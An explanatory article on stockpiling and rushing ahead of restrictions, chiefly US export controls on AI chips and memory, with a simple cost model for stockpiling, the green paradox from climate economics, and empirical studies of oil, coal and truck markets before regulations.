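# Stockpiling and rushing before AI restrictions take effect

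## How an AI restriction becomes known before it applies

An anticipatory response is a change people make in their behaviour because they expect a restriction that does not yet apply. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and exporters had to comply from 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that large shipments of HBM went to China between those dates. AI developers can respond similarly to a coming rule on their own work by releasing a model early or finishing its training early.

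Stockpiling and rushing complicate the case for precaution, the view that society should restrict a dangerous activity before the harm is certain. A restriction takes time to write and bring into force, and the activity can speed up in that time. When an export ban starts, the target country may have more chips than it would otherwise have bought by then. A coming limit on training may prompt developers to begin large training runs sooner. The restriction may still slow the activity over the following years, but an estimate of its benefit will be too high if it leaves out the early surge.

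### Export controls and who issues them

Much of the evidence from AI concerns export controls, which are rules that forbid people to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require them to get a licence first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules for "dual-use" items. BIS's *Policy Guidance* describes these as items with mainly commercial uses that may also have military ones.

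Relatively few dual-use exports need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in an overview of its work, whether an export needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. BIS can therefore tighten a control without changing the list of goods, for instance by extending a licence requirement to another country. A licence requirement can also amount to a ban. For example, BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to companies headquartered in China.

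BIS also claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made items if their makers used American technology, software or tools, as nearly all advanced chip factories do. An American rule can therefore apply to a South Korean memory maker that sells to a customer in China.

### What an AI chip is made of

The logic die is the part of an AI chip that calculates. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, before a factory packages it into a finished chip. Stacks of memory chips, called HBM, sit next to the logic die, where they hold data and pass it to the die at high speed. Packaging joins the die and the memory stacks into one component.

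The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the memory control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), explaining that a processor cannot reach its full capability unless memory capacity and bandwidth grow along with the speed of the logic. BIS set the threshold at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of a memory stack, which every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded. The control covers memory exported on its own. Once a packager has joined the memory to a logic die, other controls may apply to the finished chip.

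Chip factories deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns with light, etch material away, heat the wafer very briefly to change its electrical properties, and inspect the result for defects. The December 2024 rule covers equipment for all of these steps. A country that expects controls can therefore stockpile finished chips, loose dies, memory or chipmaking machines. A stockpile of one is less useful if another runs out, since an AI chip needs both a die and memory.

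All this equipment provides compute, the processing capacity developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes additional compute for each answer. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that the United States controlled more than 70% of the world's deployed computing capacity for AI, and reported that reliance on chips from the Chinese company Huawei had delayed the next model of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American policy also relies on developers' need for chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes the newest control as a further step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

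### The stages of a restriction

A restriction usually begins as a discussion inside government, which may leak to the press. The government then formally announces the restriction and publishes it in an official journal. Later the restriction takes effect, and any transition period ends. The newest control, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has gone through nearly all of these stages. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

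While officials are still talking among themselves, a firm has only general expectations to go on, though these can be quite strong. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, the press already expected further updates at least once a year, according to a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. A Chinese buyer who believed this had a reason to hold spare stock but couldn't know which products the next update would cover.

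Leaks can give firms a rough idea of a restriction before it is announced. An early public sign of the 2026 rule was The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, a news report from late August about a small group working on it. On 28 August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed more of that reporting, which said that the rule would target remote access through Thailand and Singapore and that the Commerce Department might show it to trade groups as early as September. A firm could learn from this roughly what the government wanted to stop and where, but not the exact threshold or the date, and it was unclear whether the department had the authority to impose such a rule. The law had not yet changed, so a firm could still place orders early, ask for faster delivery, sign contracts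 for data-centre capacity or lobby. Shortly before the announcement, two people familiar with the process said in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the department was finishing the text.

Firms no longer have to guess at a restriction's exact conditions once it is formally announced. In this case, the announcement was the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, which linked to the full rule ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Besides its provisions on data centres, the rule contained a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, and stricter checks for chip factories. According to *BIS Issues Interim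 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, people had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others.

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and took effect on 19 November. That left exporters three days, which is enough time to ship goods already in a warehouse but not to make new chips. Exporters could do much more in the 29 days that BIS allowed for memory in December 2024.

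The formal warning can be this short because the law exempts export controls from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delayed start, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in 2024. Most US regulations start as a published proposal, so everyone has months of warning while the public comments and the agency settles the final text. BIS issued both the 2024 and the 2026 rule as interim final rules, which take effect at once or soon after publication. The agency takes comments afterwards (until 19 January 2027 for the 2026 rule).

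A rule becomes legally binding on its effective date, which agencies sometimes move. BIS once postponed a rule on cybersecurity products from 19 January to 7 March. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tighter export controls on cybersecurity items delayed*, it did so to give industry time to prepare and itself time to publish more guidance. An agency can also set a later compliance date for parts of a rule. In December 2024, a BIS rule took effect on the 2nd, but exporters did not have to comply with its memory control until the 31st. BIS wanted to give firms notice of the provisions and time to work out which of their products were covered, but firms could also use those weeks to ship products.

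The notice period is the time between the first credible public sign of a restriction and the day it takes effect. It can be much longer than the formal warning. The notice period of the 2026 rule was 83 days, counted from the report of 28 August, and the official text was public for only the last few of them. Patel and colleagues write that the government and the media had signalled the memory control for many months before December 2024.

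After a rule takes effect, firms may temporarily stop more trade than it forbids. Three days after the 2026 rule took effect, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, had reportedly halted deliveries to Chinese customers, who now have to prove that their chips comply with the rules. The pause threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, including chips made with production methods about ten years old.

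### Savings clauses and grandfathering

Some trade may continue under the old rules even after the effective date, because a savings clause lets shipments or orders already under way be completed. Under the memory control's clause, goods that were on board a carrier on 6 January 2025 to fill an actual order could go ahead without a new licence if they arrived by 3 February, nine weeks after the announcement. An earlier rule on encryption products had a more generous clause, quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to eliminate reporting requirements for certain encryption items*, which also covered goods waiting on the dock for loading. An exporter rushing to beat that rule therefore had to get the goods only as far as the port, rather than onto a ship or plane. The 2026 rule has a 30-day savings clause for goods on their way, subject to conditions.

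Grandfathering means exempting, temporarily or permanently, what existed before a rule applied. Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies before the 2026 rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. A cut-off date is the date by which something must have been bought, built or released to escape a rule. Here it was the publication date, but a cut-off date can also fall before the rule takes effect.

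A transition period may last much longer than the rush before it. When BIS issued the memory control, it also issued a temporary licence, valid until the end of 2026, for certain companies whose supply chains run through China, mainly where the final product is for use outside China.

### Announced and rumoured restrictions

A restriction is announced once the responsible authority has made its content and timing public. Until then it is rumoured, even if the rumour is well informed. Whether a restriction is announced or rumoured affects what people can know about it, but is a poor guide to what will happen.

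The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of a restriction that was announced but never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published this worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025. It took effect on 13 January, with compliance required from 15 May and some security obligations starting only in January 2026, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. In May 2025 BIS said that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, noting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced it. A company that bought extra chips to beat the May deadline would have prepared for a restriction that never came. In March 2026 the Commerce Department published a plan for tiered chip licences, then revoked it a little over a week later, according to Tom's Hardware. The rumoured rule of August 2026, however,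 was issued.

An anticipatory response is much easier to measure after an announcement than after a rumour, because an announcement has a date and a text. Researchers can check whether purchases of the listed goods rose after that date while purchases of similar unlisted goods did not. It is often unclear when buyers began to take a rumour seriously, and some may have heard it privately long before the press did. In either case, a rise in purchases is weak evidence if demand was already growing, as demand for AI chips has been for years. A purchase counts as anticipatory only if the buyer expected the rule and bought more, or sooner, than it otherwise would have.

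### What people hurry to do

Most of the examples so far concern buying restricted goods. The buyer can use its stock after the rule applies, but it can stockpile only as much as suppliers can deliver in time. Customs records and company accounts often show such purchases, at least in total.

A developer might also rush to release a model before new testing requirements apply. The benefit depends largely on whether the rule exempts existing products. The model must already be nearly ready, and the developer may save time by cutting safety testing. Developers usually don't disclose why they chose a release date, and AI companies release models so often that it is hard to tell when one has launched a few weeks early.

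A developer might also hurry to finish a training run, for example if a coming rule will cap the compute anyone may use for one. How much it can speed up depends on how many chips it already has or can rent. The trained model is a set of files, which the developer could keep using and copying if the rule covered only new training. This kind of rush would be the hardest to observe because outsiders seldom know when a run began or was due to end. Developers could also use chips stockpiled before an export control to rush training after the control takes effect.

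## Why an expected restriction makes people act sooner

A company that will need AI chips next year can buy them now, but that ties up money in hardware that loses value in storage. If it waits and a restriction arrives, it will have to pay more or settle for worse chips.

### One buyer's decision

Suppose a chip's price today is 1 and the company needs the chip in t years. Holding it until then costs r + d a year, where r is the cost of finance, such as interest on a loan, and d is the share of its value that the chip loses each year as better chips come out. Buying now therefore costs about 1 + (r + d)t.

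If the company waits, there is a probability p that the restriction comes. The company must then turn to its next-best supply, which might be smuggled chips, a domestic product or rented computing capacity abroad. This costs 1 + m, where m is the extra cost as a share of today's price. If the restriction doesn't come, the company pays 1. Waiting costs 1 + pm on average, so buying now pays if

(r + d)t < pm.

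The company should buy now for every need that meets this condition. Its stock will then cover about

T = pm/(r + d) years.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the chance of a restriction is 60% (p = 0.6), the next-best supply is 60% more expensive (m = 0.6) and holding costs are 40% a year (r + d = 0.4). T is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 years, or nearly 11 months. Waiting costs $40,800 on average. If the company buys a chip now for use in six months, it pays $36,000 including holding costs, and saves $4,800. For use in a year, buying now costs $42,000, so waiting is cheaper.

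The saving is largest, at 36% of the price, for chips the company needs right after the restriction, and it falls to zero for those it needs 0.9 years later. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips would save about $16 million on average. If p were 0.3, the stock would halve but the saving would fall by three quarters, to about $4 million. Storage, staff time and the effort of raising money reduce the saving further, so a company may ignore a weak rumour even though the formula implies it should buy a small stock.

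Researchers in inventory management have long studied the simpler case in which the price is certain to rise. *Optimal Ordering Strategies for Announced Price Increases*, for example, works out what a firm should order when a supplier's increase takes effect on any specified future date. When a restriction is only possible, the calculation also has to include the probability p that it happens.

### Probability and loss of value

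The stock in the example changes a good deal with each input:

| Case | p | m | r + d | Years of stock (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weak rumour | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Certain restriction | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Good substitute available | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Poor substitute | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Chips lose value slowly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
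| Chips lose value fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Outsiders can't observe p directly, but they can sometimes infer it from purchases. In the 1990s the US Congress could vote each year to end China's preferential tariffs, which would have raised tariffs on Chinese goods by an average of 30 percentage points. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that importers stocked up before the votes. In its model, as in the formula above, the amount of stockpiling is proportional to the probability of the increase, so the paper could estimate that probability from the size of the surge. The version published in 2024 put it at about 3.2% a year on average. With holding costs of 20% a year, a risk that small would justify only about two and a half weeks of extra stock.

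The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing performance a dollar buys in new AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a buyer could get the performance of a stored chip for about 67% of its original price after a year (1/1.49), which gives a starting estimate for d of about a third. Adding 7% for finance gives the 40% in the example. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year would put T between about 1.1 and 0.8 years.

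The rate of improvement varies widely around this average. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker. With the other inputs unchanged, the slow rate would justify stockpiling nearly three years' supply, and the fast rate about seven and a half months' supply. A buyer should therefore stockpile less if a much better generation is about to arrive and the restriction may not come. If the restriction does come and covers the new generation too, the improvement matters less, because the buyer couldn't have bought those chips anyway.

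Other estimates suggest that chips lose value fast. The investor Brightman, whose figures appear in Fortune (2026), puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By that estimate, an H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), adds that data centres have limited electricity, so an operator may gain by replacing an old chip that still works once newer chips do far more work per watt.

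SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a firm that researches the chip industry, reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Spare H100s therefore became more valuable over those months. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices, shows that the median price for the oldest group of chips fell by 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose by 19%. These figures are rough because the providers and models in the index change from month to month.

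Even old chips can gain value when buyers are cut off from new ones. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chip had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. A Chinese buyer who had stored some would have been wrong to write off a third of their value each year. The A100 had still fallen behind new chips in performance, but new chips had become hard to get.

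### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats a chip as idle until the company needs it. In practice, a buyer may install its chips at once and earn something from them. If early use brings in 20% of the price each year after running costs, the net cost of holding falls from 40% to 20%, and the stock in the example doubles to 1.8 years. If it brings in 40% or more, the company would want the chips now even without a restriction, so the purchase is ordinary demand. Early use requires a data centre with spare power, cooling and networking, so a buyer without one pays the full holding cost.

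The formula also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it wants at today's price. If the rush raises that price by a share k, and the price would otherwise return to normal, the stock shrinks to T = (pm − k)/(r + d). In the example, a 20% increase cuts the stock from 0.9 to 0.4 years, and a 36% increase removes the reason to stockpile. Sellers may also run out. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online before August or September. When supply is that tight, a company with a few weeks' notice can buy little extra, however likely the restriction is.

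Supply also affects when people buy. If chips are plentiful and the date is certain, a company's cheapest plan is to wait until the last day on which delivery is still possible, since it may learn more about the restriction in the meantime. Purchases would then bunch just before the effective date. If supply is tight or the date is uncertain, the company has to order at the first credible sign of a restriction. Cloud companies bought early in 2026 even without a restriction. SemiAnalysis describes them securing hardware ahead of further price rises, which tightened supply and raised prices again.

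Finally, the company has to guess m, and prices in China show how hard that is. Nvidia's B300 chips were already under a US ban, so their price in China indicates what the next-best supply costs after a ban. In late 2025 a B300 server sold there for about 4 million yuan. By April 2026 the price was about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, against about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026), relaying Reuters. By late November 2026 sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times American prices, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

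If the American price was the same in late 2025 as in April, m rose from about 0.04 to 0.8 in a few months and was at least 4 by November. With p and r + d as in the example, a buyer would have wanted about three weeks of stock when m was 0.04, 1.2 years at the April value of 0.8, and at least six years when m was 4 or more. An AI chip usually isn't worth running for six years, so the formula no longer applies at that point, and a buyer should get as many chips as it will be able to use.

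The Next Web attributes the price rise to strong demand and tighter enforcement, including the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Strict enforcement therefore makes a ban more effective once it applies, but buyers who expect strict enforcement also have more reason to stockpile beforehand.

A buyer who cares only about average cost can use the average value of m in the formula. If m is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, the formula gives 0.9 years, the same as if m were certain to be 0.6. A company that would have to shut down without chips may want more than that as insurance. A company that expects to learn more soon may buy less for now.

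### The green paradox

Sellers can also have a reason to hurry. Economists have studied this mainly for oil, gas and coal. A policy that threatens future sales of fossil fuels can lead their owners to sell sooner, which speeds up global warming. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this problem the green paradox.

*The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) starts from an owner who can keep oil in the ground or sell it and invest the money. *An Empirical Test of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which can extract a barrel for $8 and sell it for $70, making a profit of $62. If the owner can earn 5% a year on other investments, leaving the barrel in the ground for a year is worthwhile only if next year's profit will be at least $65.10.

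Without climate policy, oil prices adjust until owners are willing to sell some oil now and keep the rest. If extraction costs nothing, this means the price rises at the rate of interest, as it would for any finite resource. This is called the Hotelling rule, after the economist Harold Hotelling. If a government announces a policy that will reduce next year's profit, owners would rather sell today. Their extra sales lower today's price, so people burn more fuel.

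Suppose the owners of a fixed stock of 100 barrels of oil would have sold 55 this decade and 45 in the next, but a new law will limit sales in the next decade to 30. If extraction is free and the owners want to sell everything, they will sell the other 15 barrels this decade instead, so the total is still 100.

In Sinn's analysis, the threat of lower profits makes owners sell sooner only if the expected loss per barrel grows over time in present value, meaning after discounting at the rate they could earn elsewhere. They change nothing if the loss stays constant and postpone sales if it shrinks. *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy* (Van der Werf and Di Maria, 2011) explains this for a carbon tax in the simple case where owners will eventually extract everything. If the tax rises at the rate of interest, an owner can't reduce its burden by selling at a different time. If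 it rises faster, selling early reduces the burden. A limit that starts on a future date is like an extreme version of a fast-rising tax, since it imposes no loss on sales made before that date.

Extraction costs weaken the paradox because they usually rise as owners use up the easy deposits, so a tax can make the most expensive deposits not worth extracting. Early sales may still rise, but total sales fall. Economists therefore distinguish a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise at first, from a strong one, in which the present value of all climate damage rises. A policy can cause the weak kind and still do good overall. Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to the Green Paradox*, reviewed these and other complications, such as limits on how fast owners can extract, and concluded that they mostly weaken the case for concern.

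Sinn is less reassured, partly because governments can't bind their successors. Even if a government promises a path that gives owners no reason to hurry, owners may expect a later government to tighten it. Van der Werf and Di Maria describe a model by Michael Hoel in which a higher tax today leads owners to expect a higher one later. With a fixed stock, extraction speeds up only if an extra dollar of tax today raises the expected future tax by more than a dollar in present value. Similarly, if each new export control makes buyers expect a much harsher one, they could have more reason to stock up on whatever is still legal.

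### How far chips resemble oil

A chipmaker can be in nearly the same position as an oil owner if it has already made chips for one country and can't easily sell them elsewhere. A ban would destroy much of the chips' value, so the maker has a reason to sell quickly and perhaps to cut its price. If other customers are waiting, it loses much less from a ban and has less reason to hurry.

In most other respects, chips are unlike oil. Sinn contrasts fossil fuels, which already exist in the ground, with cars, which are made to meet demand. Chips are like cars. Selling one today doesn't leave one fewer for the next decade, because factories can make more. An oil owner can also leave a barrel in the ground for decades at little cost, while a chip loses perhaps a third of its value in a year. Fear of a distant restriction can therefore bring oil sales forward by many years, but it would rarely justify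 storing chips for more than a year or two unless m is very high.

If chip factories are already running at full capacity, they can't make more in the short run, so extra chips for one country have to come from customers elsewhere. A rush before an export ban could then increase the targeted country's computing power without increasing the world's total. That matters a great deal for a policy about national advantage. For a policy meant to slow AI development everywhere, it matters more whether the chips go to developers who would use them more intensively.

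People can also hurry when no finite resource is involved. Van der Werf and Di Maria describe a model by Smulders, Tsur and Zemel in which fossil energy never runs out and the government announces a future carbon tax. People know that energy will be more expensive and production lower after the tax starts, so they save more beforehand and invest in equipment. The extra equipment uses energy, so emissions rise before the tax applies. This happens as long as people are not too willing to move consumption between periods, which Van der Werf and Di Maria treat as the usual case. People can also build up data centres and chips before a rule makes them more expensive, although no one in the model is trying to beat a ban on buying the equipment itself.

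### Purchases brought forward and net additions

A purchase brought forward may only change the timing of sales, in which case an equal slump follows the surge. It is a net addition if the buyer ends up with more than it would have had if the restriction had come as a surprise. Suppose companies in one country need 1,000 chips a month, and a restriction takes effect after a year. If they expect it, they build up the stock of 0.9 years from the earlier example, or 10,800 chips. Suppose also that a tighter product standard makes chips more expensive without reducing the number they need, while a ban stops all later purchases:

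| Restriction | Chips purchased in the year before | Chips purchased in the two years after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unexpected | 12,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Standard, expected | 22,800 | 13,200 | 36,000 |
| Ban, unexpected | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Ban, expected | 22,800 | 0 | 22,800 |

With a standard, each early purchase replaces a later one. The rush still does some harm, because 10,800 items in the example meet only the old standard and may stay in use for years. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found the same shift in truck sales around the 2007 US emission standard, with buyers purchasing several thousand extra trucks a month beforehand and about as many fewer afterwards. Those early purchases also had a partial benefit, since they pushed the oldest and dirtiest vehicles off the road.

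A ban leaves no later purchases for the early ones to replace, so all 10,800 chips are a net addition. The ban still reduces the total, from 36,000 to 22,800, but by much less than a surprise ban would. If the companies would have smuggled in 4,000 chips after a surprise ban, but no longer need to because of their stock, the net addition falls to 6,800.

The same distinction applies to AI developers. If a developer releases a model a month early to avoid a new testing requirement, and the model would have passed the tests, only the timing has changed. If a rule will forbid training runs above a certain size, a run finished beforehand is a net addition, unless the developer would have finished it by then anyway.

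Stockpiling is also harder to measure before a ban than before a new standard. After a standard takes effect, researchers can look for a slump in sales to see whether buyers had brought purchases forward. A ban stops sales whether or not anyone stockpiled, so researchers can learn little about the earlier surge from the fall. They have to estimate how much people would have bought before the ban if they had not expected it, which is difficult when demand is growing fast. Even for a standard, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins warn that comparing sales just before and just after it takes effect mixes the shift in the timing of purchases with the lasting effect of the rule.

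### When expectation slows activity

An expected restriction discourages investments that need many years of revenue to pay off. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and would earn $25 million a year for six years, or $150 million in all. There is a 60% chance that a rule will cut off its customers after two years, limiting its revenue to $50 million. Ignoring interest, expected revenue is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = $90 million, which is less than the cost, so the investor doesn't build it. At a 50% chance, the project would break even. Someone stockpiling chips can expect to use them after the rule takes effect, whereas this investor would lose the data centre's customers before recovering its cost.

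People can therefore rush or hold back depending on how quickly an asset pays for itself. If the data centre earned $60 million a year, it would recover its cost before the rule could apply, and the investor would have a reason to build it sooner. Faster construction would have a similar effect.

An exemption for existing activity gives people a reason to hurry only if it lasts long enough to be useful. For example, the US rule of November 2026 included a 90-day transition. An investor who had known this in advance, and doubted that a licence would follow, would have gained at most about three months of extra business by building a data centre early. The formula for T gives too large a stock if the owner may use its chips only for a limited time after the rule applies. If the exemption covers only activity that began before a date already past, there is no incentive to hurry.

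Developers and suppliers also can't rush if every chip and factory is already in use. An expected restriction can then only affect prices, change who gets the available supply, and discourage investment in new capacity. Announcing it could therefore slow activity even before it takes effect.

People may also invest in substitutes. In another of Hoel's models, which Van der Werf and Di Maria review, an expected increase in the carbon tax encourages investment in clean energy, some of which is available at once. If the cost of extracting more fuel later is low enough, demand for fossil fuel falls immediately and the green paradox does not occur. A Chinese developer that expects tighter controls might likewise adapt its software to domestic chips early and buy fewer American chips while they are still legal.

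Fear of punishment can also discourage buying. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, many Chinese technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because it might expose them to US sanctions. For these companies, holding chips carries legal risk as well as financing costs and loss of value. They may rent computing power instead, which reduces their stockpiles but not necessarily their use of American chips.

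Expecting a restriction to be lifted gives buyers a reason to wait. *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?* (Khan and Khederlarian, 2018) found that imports slumped before scheduled tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement, as firms used up their inventories and waited for lower prices. Chip buyers who expect a control to end soon have the same reason to put off expensive purchases on the grey market.

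## What has been measured outside AI

Economists have measured anticipatory responses to several environmental laws and to one climate bill that never passed. They use different methods, and their estimates for the same law sometimes conflict.

### Oil and coal during the Waxman-Markey debate

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill. It would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The cap would have started in 2013 and cut emissions by 83% by 2050. The Senate worked on a similar bill but abandoned it in 2010.

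During the debate, people could bet on the outcome through a website called Intrade. One contract paid a dollar if the United States established a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, so a price of 30 cents implied a chance of about 30%. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill. Norman and Schlenker used these odds to test the green paradox. If expecting a restriction makes owners of fossil fuels sell sooner, oil should have become cheaper whenever the bill became more likely to pass.

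They looked at oil futures, contracts that fix a price today for oil delivered later, in this case 1 to 24 months ahead. For the days from May 2009 to December 2010, they estimated the equation

Δy = α + βΔx + γΔz.

Here Δy is the percentage change in the futures price that day, Δx is the change in the probability of a bill, and Δz is the percentage change in the S&P 500, an index of US share prices. The term α is an average for the month, and γ measures how closely oil follows the stock market. The important number is β, the percentage by which the oil price would change if the bill went from no chance to certain. Norman and Schlenker estimated β at −3.44 using all days, and at −7.08 using only the 26 days when the probability moved by at least 5 percentage points.

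Bad economic news could produce the same pattern if it lowered demand for oil and also changed the bill's odds of passing. Three checks count against this explanation. Copper and aluminium prices also follow the stock market, but they did not respond to those odds. The amount of oil in storage fell along with the price, whereas weak demand usually raises it. The price of oil for delivery in two years fell at least as much as the price for delivery next month, although most price shocks fade over time.

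Norman and Schlenker assumed that long-run oil use rises by 0.6% for each 1% fall in price. On that assumption, a price fall of 3.44% means that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by about 2% before the cap applied. An earlier version of their paper gave a range of 2% to 4%, and the same calculation with a price fall of 7.08% gives 4.2%.

Nobody observed this extra consumption directly. The 2% estimate is probably too high for the first year or so, because people need time to respond to cheaper oil, for example by buying larger cars. Norman and Schlenker used a short-run response of 0.26% to estimate the effect of the debate itself. Using the same figure for the bill's passage would lower that estimate from 2% to 0.9%. Because the bill failed, the estimated effect of the debate was far smaller, at 8 or 10 million tonnes of extra oil over 20 months (the paper gives both figures),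 or about what the world uses in a day.

The prediction market is a weak point. On days when anyone traded the contract, the median volume was only 12. Two copies of the Intrade data also differ by a day on when the odds changed. The result depends on Norman and Schlenker having chosen the right copy, because the effect disappears when they pair oil prices with the next day's odds. They found some support outside the prediction market in June 2015, when a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered the government to cut emissions further and oil futures fell by 0.55% to 0.9% after allowing for the stock market. But that is only one day, and other news could have moved the price.

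Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, relied on a single event. In April 2010, Senator Lindsey Graham walked out of the group writing the Senate's climate bill, on the weekend before its planned unveiling. Coal futures then rose by more than the wider market would explain. A 2013 version of the paper put the rise at $1.30 per short ton (2,000 pounds). This suggests that the prospect of the bill had been keeping coal prices down. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by April 2010, well under 1% of annual US emissions.

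The price rise seems to have come from people storing more coal after the bill collapsed. While a cap still looked likely, stored coal was worth less because the bill would have made it costly to use later, even if it had been bought years earlier. Its owners therefore had a reason to burn it sooner. Chip buyers facing an export control have the opposite incentive, because the control mainly stops new purchases and so makes existing stock more valuable.

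In the 2013 version, Lemoine also concluded that the bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed, despite the early increase. Because it failed, no later cuts made up for the extra emissions.

Other news can distort a study of one weekend, and Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico unfolded in the same week. The odds on Intrade fell by 5 points on Saturday and another 5 on Sunday, then recovered by nearly 5 on Monday, so it is unclear how much traders learned and when. Norman and Schlenker found no reliable response to the odds in their data on coal futures. They suggest that air-quality rules already limited the future use of coal in the United States, so a climate bill would have changed less for coal than for oil.

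### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program did become law, so researchers can study what power plants did before it took effect. President George H. W. Bush signed it in November 1990, and it capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal plants release, starting in January 1995 with 263 older and dirtier generating units. Mine owners therefore had four years' warning that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell.

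*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) examined monthly coal deliveries to American power plants from 1986 to 1994. It found that spot-market coal, which plants buy for prompt delivery without a long-term contract, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and that the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%.

The evidence on prices is weaker than it looks because there was no unaffected coal market for comparison, and prices already varied a lot before the law. Adjusted for other factors, coal was 28 cents per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) cheaper in 1987 than in 1986, twice the 14-cent drop that Di Maria and colleagues link to the law.

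Newer plants provided a better comparison for the amount of coal bought, because they already had to meet federal sulphur limits and had little room to respond. If the older plants had rushed to burn cheap coal before 1995, their purchases should have risen relative to those of newer plants in the same states, but on average they did not. The older plants didn't switch to dirtier coal either, and on the spot market they bought somewhat cleaner coal.

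The exception was older plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, whose purchases rose by about 14% to 17% relative to those of the other older plants. Most plants had little use for cheap coal because they had already arranged their supply through long-term contracts, which lasted about ten years on average. They also had to produce whatever electricity their customers needed.

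### Trucks before new emission standards

In 2007 the United States introduced stricter emission standards for heavy-truck engines. New trucks needed filters that made them more expensive and, buyers feared, less reliable. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, which includes the tractors that pull long-distance trailers, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted sales from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the month, then measured how far actual sales departed from the prediction around the deadline.

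*Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) puts the surge that Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found at 32,000 extra trucks in the seven months before the standard. It puts the slump at 36,000 fewer trucks in the seven months after. The extra trucks equaled about two months' sales at the rate of early 2007.

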